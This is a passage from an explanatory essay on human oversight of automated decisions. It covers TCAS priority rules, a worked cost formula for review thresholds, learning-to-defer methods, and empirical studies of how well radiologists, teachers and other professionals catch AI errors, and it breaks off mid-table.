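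The strongest reason for requiring pilots to obey TCAS is coordination. TCAS gives the two aircraft opposite commands, so a pilot who does the opposite of what it commands may steer towards the other aircraft if its pilot is obeying. A fighter pilot who overrides Auto GCAS does not disrupt a coordinated manoeuvre by another aircraft, which may be one reason why overriding it is more acceptable.

TCAS also has more current information than the controller. According to a safety notice reported by FlightGlobal, TCAS takes priority partly because ground radar updates are slower and less accurate, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. After Überlingen, BFU recommended that Zurich's radar update at least every eight seconds. Even at that rate, a controller would see only four or five updates in 35 seconds, and two aircraft closing as fast as those over Überlingen would come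 almost three kilometres nearer between updates. The notice adds that pilots who think they can see the other aircraft may be looking at the wrong one.

A later near miss supports the rule. Learmount reports in FlightGlobal that the pilot of a Boeing 767 ignored a command to descend and climbed on a controller's instruction, while the crew of an Airbus A319 followed a command to climb. The aircraft passed 400 feet apart vertically and half a kilometre apart horizontally.

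Accidents and near misses in which somebody disobeyed a TCAS command can show that disobeying is dangerous, but not how often obeying causes harm. To compare the two, investigators would need to examine a large number of commands, including those that pilots followed and those that turned out to be unnecessary. The argument from coordination doesn't depend on such a count, so the case for some fixed priority is stronger than the case for any particular estimate of how much safer TCAS makes flying.

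The rule can also require pilots to obey unnecessary commands. TCAS can issue a command when an aircraft is climbing quickly towards its assigned height, even if the pilot intends to level off safely below another aircraft. To prevent such commands, UK CAA's *GM7 SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* advises pilots to climb or descend at less than 1,500 feet a minute over the last 1,000 feet when they know that another aircraft is near the next level.

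ICAO reports that some pilots ignore TCAS commands or do the opposite, despite the rule. An EASA safety bulletin describes crews who thought their manuals let them disregard a command because of what they could see outside. The same bulletin calls the crew's timely response the most important factor in how well the system performs. The exception for dangerous commands is necessary because TCAS could command a manoeuvre that the aircraft can't safely make, but it also gives a pilot who doubts a command a reason to hesitate.

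Other pilots give the machine too much authority. TCAS first warns the crew about nearby traffic and then, if necessary, commands a manoeuvre. *ACAS Bulletin 22*, a safety newsletter, reports cases in which pilots ignored controllers after the first warning, or just because they saw another aircraft on the display. Controllers plan several minutes ahead and may already have resolved the conflict. According to *ACAS Bulletin 19*, pilots who manoeuvre before TCAS commands it sometimes bring aircraft closer together than the rules allow.

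A ban on human intervention needs a clear start and finish. With TCAS, the aircraft collision avoidance system, the ban starts with a spoken command and ends when the system announces "Clear of Conflict", usually within a minute. An AI system that runs a water works all day has no such end point, so a similar ban could keep its operators out indefinitely.

The controller also needs to know when the ban has started. The BFU recommended that aircraft send TCAS commands to the ground automatically, because radio reports can arrive late or get lost. If the Zurich controller had seen the command to climb on a screen, he would have had no reason to tell the Tupolev a second time to descend.

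## How can a review threshold be calculated?

Even if a person has time to step in, an organisation has to decide whether each review is worth its cost. It can compare the expected loss with and without a review to find a threshold, the chance of error above which a case should go to a person.

Suppose the benefits office's tool proposes to stop a payment. The office can let the stop go ahead or have an officer check it first. Calculating the threshold requires six quantities, and the values used here are invented.

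| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the proposed stop is wrong | Varies by case |
| L | Loss if a wrong stop goes ahead | £10,000 |
| c | Cost of one review | £20 |
| h | Officer's catch rate | 0.9 |
| f | Officer's wrongful override rate | 0.02 |
| M | Loss if the officer cancels a correct stop | £1,000 |

L is high because a family that loses its only income may fall behind on the rent and lose its home. M is the money paid to someone who isn't entitled to it.

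Without a review, the expected loss is p·L. With a review, the office always pays c. The officer also misses some wrong stops, which adds p·(1−h)·L, and cancels some correct ones, which adds (1−p)·f·M. Review therefore pays when

p·h·L > c + (1−p)·f·M

The left side is the loss the officer can expect to prevent. The right side is the cost of the officer's time and of the officer's own mistakes. Solving for p gives the threshold:

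p* = (c + f·M) / (h·L + f·M)

With the values in the table, the threshold is 40 divided by 9,020, or about 0.44 percent. The officer should check any stop with more than about one chance in 225 of being wrong. A tool that is right 98 percent of the time is not nearly accurate enough for the officer to skip review, unless it can identify the cases in which it is much more reliable.

The formula also shows whether reviewing the thousand files in the earlier example was worthwhile. The officer caught 12 of 20 errors but changed 10 of 980 correct decisions to wrong ones. At these costs, the review prevented £120,000 of losses, and cost £20,000 in the officer's time and £10,000 in new mistakes. If every mistake had cost only £500, the same review would have prevented £6,000 of losses and cost £25,000.

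### What a poor reviewer changes

Suppose a second officer catches only 40 percent of wrong stops and cancels 5 percent of correct ones. The threshold rises to 70 divided by 4,050, or about 1.7 percent. The table gives the expected loss per case for both officers.

| Chance that the stop is wrong | No review | Careful officer | Poor officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | £20 | £42 | £82 |
| 1% | £100 | £50 | £130 |
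| 5% | £500 | £89 | £368 |

When a stop has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the poor officer does more harm than good. Out of 1,000 such stops, this officer catches 4 of the 10 wrong ones but cancels about 50 of the 990 correct ones.

The unreviewed stops are exactly as risky under the higher threshold as they were before, but the office no longer has a worthwhile way to check them. The formula compares only this officer's review with no review. An office with a poor reviewer could also improve the review, find another reviewer, or stop using the tool for these decisions.

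Improving the review often saves a lot of money. At a 5 percent chance of error, the careful officer saves £279 more per case than the poor one. The office could spend up to that much per case on extra time or better information if this brought the poor officer up to the same standard. If an officer catches nothing, review only adds cost, however risky the case. These calculations require h, which an office can measure by placing known errors among real cases.

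### Chow's rule and learning to defer

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), by the IBM researcher C. K. Chow, addresses a simpler version of this problem. It describes the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can decline to classify an input, which engineers call rejecting it. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the system should reject an input whenever its probability of misclassifying it exceeds the rejection penalty.

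*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a rejection cost of 0.2. The system answers "yes" if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and rejects everything in between. For a choice between two answers, the rejection cost must be below 0.5, because a coin toss is wrong only half the time and would otherwise do at least as well as rejecting.

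Chow's rule is the cost formula with a perfect reviewer, for whom h is 1 and f is 0. The threshold is then c/L, or 0.2 percent for the benefits office. If the office used this threshold with the poor officer, it would send that officer every case between 0.2 and 1.7 percent, where the review costs more than it saves.

More recent methods, known as learning to defer, account for the human expert's mistakes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard version, in which a classifier makes predictions and a rejector decides whether the classifier or the expert should handle each case. Developers train both on cases labelled with the correct answer and the expert's answer. Mistakes by the classifier and the expert count equally, so the best rejector sends a case to the expert when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right.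 For example, if a radiologist is right about 85 percent of the time on a certain kind of scan, the rejector leaves such a scan to the classifier when the classifier's confidence is 90 percent, but sends it to the radiologist when that confidence is only 70 percent.

This is also a special case of the cost formula. If review costs nothing and all mistakes are equally harmful, review is worthwhile when the officer corrects more decisions than they spoil, or p·h > (1−p)·f.

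The main advantage of learning to defer is that h and f can vary from case to case. An officer may be good at spotting errors in payslips and bad at spotting them in foreign bank statements, and a rejector can learn the difference. But the developers need plenty of examples of the officer's work, and the officer has to keep performing in the same way.

People often become less accurate as they work. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. The share of healthy scans they correctly cleared fell from 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) uses another set of results, in which the share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 consecutive readings.

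Both papers propose systems that take such changes into account. Mou and colleagues' system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right. It beat standard learning to defer on three tasks, but the experts in those tests were simulated. A benefits office may not learn that an officer was wrong until an appeal months later, which is too late for the system to respond to a temporary drop in the officer's accuracy.

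### More cases than hours

The formula assumes that the office can always get another review for £20. In practice, the office might have time to check only 50 of the 200 stops above the threshold. It should then calculate the net benefit of each review, p·h·L − c − (1−p)·f·M, and start with the highest.

Ranking cases by the net benefit of review can give a different order from ranking them by the chance of error. Suppose one decision would stop a family's rent money, with a 2 percent chance of being wrong and a loss of £10,000 if it is. Another would cancel a small top-up, with a 20 percent chance of being wrong and a loss of £500 if it is. For the careful officer, review has a net benefit of £140 in the rent case and £54 in the top-up case, but a confidence cutoff would put the top-up first.

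The length of each review matters too. Suppose £20 buys half an hour of review, the rent case takes an hour and a top-up takes 15 minutes. An hour on the rent case then gains £120, while an hour on four top-ups gains £256. An office may still want to protect the family first, but it should realise that this choice gains £136 less.

Reviewers can't save spare time from one day for another, so *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits the number of cases each expert can take in each batch, such as a day's work, instead of over the whole period. A team that can review 50 cases a day can review 1,000 in a month of 20 working days, but if 400 urgent cases arrive the day before rent is due, it can review only 50 of them that day.

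A shortage of officers has the same effect as a higher threshold. If reviewing the most valuable case the office had to skip would have had a net benefit of £100, it would have been worth paying up to £100 more than usual for one more review that day. An office that raises its threshold to match its staff is making a staffing decision, even if it calls this a decision about risk.

### How confidence cutoffs fail

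The calculations so far used the true chance that each stop was wrong, but the office has only the tool's score. A score is well calibrated if, for example, the tool is right in about 98 percent of the cases to which it assigns 98 percent confidence. Chow assumed exact probabilities. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, warn that his rule is not appropriate when a system estimates them from data, as nearly all systems do.

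A single cutoff also works properly only if the scores are equally reliable for every kind of case. If the tool's confidence is accurate for employees but too high for self-employed people, the same cutoff will leave too many self-employed claimants without review. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes separate thresholds for different classes and reports that they worked better on remote-sensing images. Separate thresholds need more data, because the office has to check enough cases in each group.

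Small errors in the scores matter a great deal when the threshold is as low as 0.44 percent. Suppose the tool is 99.8 percent confident about a group of stops but is right on only 98 percent of them. The office would skip these reviews and lose an expected £200 per case, although the careful officer could have reduced that to about £60. Detecting such errors also takes a lot of work. To be 95 percent sure that a group's error rate is below 0.44 percent, the office would have to check about 680 randomly chosen cases from that group and find no errors.

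Conditions can also change after the office has set its cutoff. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish between ambiguous cases, where the evidence supports either decision, and novel cases, which are unlike anything in the training data. Novel cases can come from a broken sensor, a gradual change in the population or deliberate deception. A model may give a confident answer to a case that its training data doesn't cover, such as a claimant with a new type of work contract. One remedy is a separate filter that measures only how closely a case resembles the training data, without using the model's confidence.

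A software update can change which cases a threshold selects for review. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a program that scores breast scans from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Of the cancers found at screening, 87.1 percent had the top score with the older version and 93.5 percent with the newer one. A clinic that gave extra attention only to scans scoring 10 would have selected more of these cancers after installing the update, but it can't assume that the next update will have the same effect.

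The same comparison included interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Fewer than half of these scored 10, the top score, with either version, so a rule that relied on that score would have missed most of them. Some may have been invisible or not yet present at the time of the scan, so a lower score was not necessarily a software error.

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, have a similar problem. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs and found that an agent or a tool had flagged something as wrong in only 31 percent. Sending every flagged run to a person would therefore have left most of the failures unreviewed. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, but the agents usually did nothing about it. The study used an AI model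 to analyse the runs. It covered only failures, so it doesn't measure how often such flags would have interrupted successful work.

A cutoff can leave most errors without review even if the scores are perfect. Suppose the tool proposes 100,000 stops, of which 95,000 have a 0.2 percent chance of being wrong and 5,000 have a 3 percent chance. The office reviews only the 5,000, which contain 150 wrong stops, while the other 95,000 contain 190. The careful officer catches 135 of the 340 errors, or 40 percent. Reviewing the other 95,000 would cost about £3.8 million and prevent £1.7 million in losses, so under the formula the office should not review them, and those 190 people go without their money. The office won't know about these errors unless it checks a random sample or the people appeal.

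### Equal accuracy, unequal review

READY, a benchmark from the AI company Scale AI, measures how much human review an AI agent needs before an organisation can rely on it. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records. One type of question was whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated how confident it was.

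The researchers set a target for the share of final verdicts that had to be right and looked for the cutoff that met it with the least human review, without assigning a numerical penalty to mistakes. They chose each cutoff using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5 percent. Reaching a target of 76 percent required human review of 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases (147 in the test half) but only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's (111).

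The difference came from the quality of their confidence scores. When one right and one wrong verdict were picked at random, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for GPT-5.4. Chance would give 50 percent. After the cutoff removed the doubtful cases, about 84 percent of Sonnet 5's remaining verdicts were right, compared with 78 percent of GPT-5.4's.

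Some systems' confidence scores were almost useless for choosing which cases a person should review. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and the only cutoff that met the target sent every case to a person. Gemini models gave a confidence of 100 percent in as many as 73 percent of cases, and no cutoff can separate the good verdicts from the bad ones among those cases.

Chatrath and colleagues chose to compare GPT-5.4 with Sonnet 5 because the models had similar accuracy but quite different scores. The comparison proves that such a gap can occur, but not that it is typical. Comparing models at a single target can also mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax-M3 and better confidence scores, but needed nearly twice as much review because its nearest available cutoff was stricter than necessary and put it far above the target.

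The benchmark tests how systems route cases to reviewers, but not how well reviewers correct them, because no clinician reviewed the cases. The researchers assumed that a person would get 90 percent of them right, which means that no amount of review could raise a system above 90 percent. Sonnet 5 would have met the target if reviewers had been right only 68 percent of the time, while GPT-5.4 needed 81 percent. A system with better scores can therefore meet the target with less accurate reviewers. Real reviewers might well do worse than 90 percent, since they receive the cases that were hard for the system.

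### The Swedish breast-screening trial

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In Sweden, the MASAI trial tested whether an AI risk score could be used to identify which mammograms need a second radiologist. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covers 105,915 women who attended screening at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022.

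The researchers randomly assigned the women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, a program called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 or that the program failed to score.

The program also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to look at the scan before turning on the marks.

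Transpara's default settings were meant to put about 10 percent of scans at each score. In the trial, only 7.2 percent scored 10, so fewer scans than expected got a second reader. A clinic that had staffed for 10 percent would have had more radiologists than it needed, but the share could as easily have been higher than expected.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
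| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |

In the AI group, the radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. They also didn't simply follow the program. It flagged the roughly 1 percent of scans with the highest risk, and the radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false. Hernström and colleagues report that they recalled only 39 percent of them.

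Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published a year later, reports that the rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported screening as no worse if the trial could rule out an increase of 20 percent or more. The upper limit of 1.18 narrowly met this standard.

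The interval runs from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise, so ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the result when it reports that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12 percent.

The trial is strong evidence that the programme could drop most second readings without missing many more cancers, but weaker evidence about the cutoff itself. The AI chose the number of readers and also gave them scores and marks to help them read. The extra detection probably came from the scores and marks, because removing a reader would not by itself find more cancers. The trial also tested only one cutoff, so it cannot show whether 9 would have been better than 10.

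The trial also did not test what happens if no radiologist looks at a low-risk scan. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 12 studies, includes one in which the AI decided which scans went to the readers. Cancer detection fell from 8.60 to 8.19 per 1,000 women and recalls fell from 36 to 28 per 1,000, or about 19 fewer recalls for every cancer missed. A recall means anxiety and more tests, and a missed cancer can mean death, so somebody has to decide how many recalls are as bad as one missed cancer.

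### Can anyone price a home or a life?

Many people think it is wrong to put a price on the loss of a home, a person's liberty or a life. A common reply is that every threshold already implies one. If the benefits office uses the careful officer and reviews a decision to stop benefits only when it has more than a 2 percent chance of being wrong, it is acting as though a wrong stop costs £2,200. This is a good answer to officials who say that their threshold involves no price, but it doesn't show that £2,200 is the right one. Once the office publishes the figure, claimants can argue that it is too low.

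The price is also very uncertain. The threshold is 4.3 percent if L is £1,000 and 0.04 percent if L is £100,000, so an office could get almost any threshold it wanted by choosing a suitable L. However, people can agree on a decision without agreeing on the price. A stop with a 5 percent chance of being wrong is worth reviewing if the loss is more than about £870, and few people would put the loss of a family's only income below that.

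The organisation choosing L rarely suffers the loss. The office pays for the officer's time and for any overpayments, while the family faces eviction. If the office counted only its own costs from a wrong stop, say £200 to handle an appeal, its threshold would rise to 20 percent. This is a good reason to have someone outside the office set L, or at least check it.

Some people would object to adding up the losses at all, even if each were valued accurately. Under the formula, savings spread over 95,000 reviews outweighed the harm to 190 people who wrongly lost their money. But if claimants have a right to a fair decision, a high average cost of checking files does not justify leaving any one claimant's file unchecked. Similarly, under the safeguards in Article 22 of the GDPR, a person's right to ask for human intervention does not depend on how likely the system is to be wrong.

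The best reply is to set limits first and compare costs only within them. With READY, an organisation can cap the probability of a particular severe failure and then look for the cheapest arrangement that stays under the cap. But the organisation still has to choose a number for the cap, and someone who refuses to price an eviction may be just as unwilling to accept one wrongful eviction in 10,000 decisions. Review can't eliminate errors either, since 34 of the 340 wrong stops would still go through if the careful officer checked all 100,000.

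If the law requires a person to look at every case, the office can't use the formula to skip any, but the formula can still help it decide how much to spend on each review. For a stop with a 3 percent chance of being wrong, raising the catch rate from 40 to 90 percent prevents £150 of expected loss, more than seven times the review's original £20 cost.

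## Do reviewers catch the errors they are there to catch?

We invented the figure of 90 percent for the share of the tool's errors that the careful officer caught in the cost calculation, and people who plan real reviews often have to assume a figure too. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food benefits, assumes that reviewers correct 80 percent of the real errors that an AI system flags for them, and also tests 60 percent as a low estimate. Those reviewers have the advantage of a flag that tells them where to look. In several experiments where the machine's own answer was wrong, people corrected fewer than 60 percent of the errors.

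### Teachers and an unfair mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to each check a mark of 5 out of 10 on one student exercise and give the mark they thought it deserved. A list beside the exercise showed which of its five answers were right. The 5 was either too harsh, because four answers were right and the fair mark was 8, or too lenient, because only one was right and the fair mark was 2. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or to an AI grading system.

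The researchers made the fair mark easy to work out from the list, so that any difference between the two groups would come from the supposed source of the mark rather than the difficulty of the exercise.

In the harsh version, the teachers' marks were on average 1.4 points away from the fair one when the 5 supposedly came from a colleague, and 1.6 points away when it supposedly came from an AI system. That is a difference of 0.2 points, or about 14 percent. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues put it at 0.3 points, which they report as a 22 percent increase. In the lenient version, the supposed source made no clear difference.

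The AI label therefore had a fairly small effect. The error that remained under both labels is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on reviewers. A teacher who changed nothing would have been 3 points off, so about 53 percent of the harsh error remained with the AI label and 46 percent with the colleague label. For the lenient mark, 60 and 64 percent of the error remained. Perhaps many teachers didn't want to give anyone a 2, whoever had suggested the 5.

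These averages don't show how many teachers corrected the harsh mark. If every teacher had either given the fair mark of 8 or kept the 5, then 47 percent would have corrected the AI's mark and 54 percent the colleague's. But the averages would be the same if every teacher had raised the mark by about a point and a half, which would leave every student below the 8 they earned.

The AI label had the largest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The effect was close to zero for older teachers and those less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the estimates overlap, so a school shouldn't choose its reviewers by age. Still, the results don't support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology are better at checking it.

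When the teachers were asked afterwards how willing they would be to let AI grade students, they averaged −1 on a scale from −5 to +5. Reviewers can evidently doubt a system in general and still leave a good part of its mistake uncorrected.

### Doctors and a failing program

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when a reliable system starts to malfunction. They recruited 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students in Germany. Each participant classified 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal, with advice from a program. The researchers told them the program had been right 96 percent of the time in earlier testing.

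In fact, the researchers had edited its advice so that it was right in 90 percent of the first ten cases, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the sound wave shown on the screen also came from a different recording, as a further clue that something had broken.

Half of the participants saw the program's advice before they answered. The other half had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the advice. Researchers call this technique cognitive forcing, and Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help people catch the program's errors.

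The last block gives an unusually clear catch rate because there were only two possible answers and the program's was always wrong, so every correct final answer was a successful override. Participants got 58 percent right overall. Those who saw the advice first got 65 percent, and those who judged first got 52 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing. With only 24 people in each group, the gap between them could be chance, so the trial is better evidence that judging first didn't help than that it did harm.

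The group that judged first also shows how the advice affected people's answers. Their accuracy before seeing the advice stayed roughly the same through all four blocks, but their final accuracy fell below that level as the program got worse, so they must have changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. The mismatched picture is unlikely to explain this, because they had seen the same picture when they first answered.

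Most participants overrode some of the ten wrong answers without reporting afterwards that the program had got worse. When the researchers asked for comments at the end, six of the 48 mentioned that it had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a decline. This matters because, under the EU's AI Act, overseers are expected to be able to detect malfunctions as well as override individual outputs. A doctor who reports a malfunction can help all the patients who come afterwards, beyond the one helped by overriding a wrong answer.

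In the first block, the program got nine of the ten recordings right, while the participants got 81 percent right, so they would have done better by accepting all of its answers. They must therefore have wrongly overridden between about 10 and 21 percent of the program's correct answers, depending on how many of them caught its one mistake.

### Radiologists with good and bad advice

An earlier experiment compared reviewers with different amounts of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each scan came with a suggested category on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, to make the product seem credible,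 and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right category 20 percent of the time, moderately experienced ones 25 percent and very experienced ones 46 percent. When the suggestion was right, all three groups agreed with it in about 80 percent of cases. The very experienced radiologists therefore caught errors more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but wrongly overrode correct suggestions about as often, in roughly one case in five. The radiologists would probably have misread some of the scans they got wrong even without a suggestion.

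The researchers planted the errors in these experiments, but Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues used a real program that made its own mistakes in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 patients at Stanford's hospitals. The program, CheXpert, estimated the probability that a patient had each of several conditions. The researchers varied whether radiologists saw these estimates and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results.

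Most of the conditions had no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The program by itself was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own towards them, but their accuracy did not improve on average because the gains and losses cancelled out. They became more accurate when the program was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain. The estimates also made radiologists more accurate if they had been unsure without the program, and less accurate if they had been confident that the patient didn't have the condition.

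A perfectly rational reader could not lose accuracy in this way, because they could give an uncertain estimate little weight. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the losses partly to double counting. The radiologists treated the program's estimate as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same image they had read. On average, though, they gave its estimates too little weight, which is the reverse of automation bias. Offering them a chance at a $120 bonus for accuracy didn't change the results significantly.

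This is a problem for a confidence cutoff, which sends a person the cases where the program is uncertain. If the radiologist also sees the program's estimate, their review may be less accurate than if they had seen only the X-ray. A hospital could still use the cutoff but hide the estimate, as DWP hides its risk score. Agarwal and colleagues similarly conclude from their cost calculations that most cases should go either to the program alone or to a radiologist who can't see its estimates.

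Clinical history did bring the radiologists' estimates closer to the specialists' answer, by about 4 percent. The program had no access to this history, so the experiment supports one of the usual reasons for keeping a person involved, which is that the person may have information the machine doesn't.

### Recruiters and bankers with biased advice

A discriminatory system may favour men slightly too often without ever making a recommendation that is obviously wrong. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals counteract this kind of error. The study, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

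The researchers first had 528 other people act as applicants, who did timed sums and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The recruiters earned more if the applicant they chose got more sums right, and the bankers earned more if theirs repaid more.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

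The warning didn't make reviewers more cautious. They were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Even when the system rated one applicant well above the other, they chose the recommended applicant only about 55 percent of the time.

Without advice, the professionals tended to favour women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic system, they favoured men.

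The Commission has summarised this study in two ways that sound contradictory but can both be true. EU Policy Lab (2024), an account by the Commission's policy design team, emphasised that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The professionals with the generic system made more than 5,700 choices, and over that many, even a weak influence can turn a preference for women into a preference for men. A manager who looked at any one choice would be unlikely to see anything wrong with it.

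A less worrying explanation is that the professionals may have seen the bias but had a financial reason not to correct it. Most of them would have earned more by following either system all the time, because their pay depended on the applicants' performance. The researchers warned them about discrimination but did not pay them to avoid it. In interviews afterwards, participants said that they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The experiment therefore shows that a warning was not enough to make them correct the bias when doing so could cost them money, but not that they couldn't see it. Recruiters and bank clerks may well face the same incentive at work.

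### When review improves the result

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together performed. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

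On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. They fell short of the better one by an average of 0.23 standard deviations, which is small. Expressing differences in standard deviations, a unit of how much results normally vary, makes scores from unrelated tasks comparable.

An organisation deciding whether to add a review point needs to know whether the machine performs better with a reviewer than without one. In the meta-analysis, this depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, outperforming people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

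Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for several tasks. In one, people identified birds in photographs. The AI was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 81 percent, and people who saw the AI's answer 90 percent. For every 100 photographs, the AI made 27 errors and reviewers made 10, so reviewers must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's errors, a catch rate of at least 63 percent.

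In another task, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was again right 73 percent of the time, and people alone were right 55 percent of the time. Together they reached 69 percent, so the reviewers overturned more correct answers than wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Before adding a reviewer, an organisation can therefore have some staff do the task without the machine and check whether they do better than it does. The check has to use the cases that the threshold will send to the reviewer. An officer may be worse than the tool on ordinary payments but better on unusual ones, particularly if the officer can phone the claimant. Most of the experiments gave people every case, so they provide little evidence about such selective review. They also used AI systems from 2023 or earlier.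 Machines have since overtaken people at more tasks, so the kind of review tested would probably now worsen results on more of them.

Later work suggests that the experiments may have understated how well people can do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. A typical participant saw about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice cases. Only 10 of the papers had conditions where participants were told the right answer after each case. In the others, people had little chance to find out when the machine was wrong.

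With this feedback, the combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone (by 0.12 standard deviations), and without it slightly worse (by 0.17). Neither difference was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider in studies where the AI explained its answers. In those studies, the combination did 0.30 standard deviations better with feedback and 0.31 worse without it.

The loss for explanations without feedback is fairly well established, since it is based on 148 results. The gain with feedback is based on only 24, and its plausible range includes zero. Berger and colleagues also point out that none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as by using easier tasks. Feedback is promising but still needs proper testing.

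Examples from real work are harder to find. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three X-ray experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents, including a lead agent and several specialised ones. The person caught 12 percent of the specialised agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26 percent in the third.

These rates are less poor than they look, because the agents also corrected themselves and one another, so the person did not have to find every error. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person looked at whether the results made physical sense. In one case, the person saw that the measurements all fell on a grid with points 0.05 millimetres apart, although the settings allowed steps of 0.01 millimetres. An agent then found and corrected the fault in the software. In another, the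 person noticed that the measurements had drifted towards one type of structure in the sample, which led the agents to correct a bias in how they chose where to measure.

A reviewer with a low catch rate can therefore still be worth having if they find errors that nothing else would. The formula for the benefits office doesn't capture this, because it compares one officer with no check at all. If the office already has an automatic check that catches most errors, the officer's value depends on how many of the remaining errors they find.

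### The results side by side

The table gives the catch rate where the data allow it, and the nearest available measure where they don't. Some of the rates are calculated from the published averages.

| Study | Task | Machine's error | Catch rate or nearest measure | Wrongful override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goulas and colleagues | Marking an exercise | Mark 3 points too low | Average error after review: 1.6 points with AI label, 1.4 with colleague's | Not tested, as every mark was wrong |
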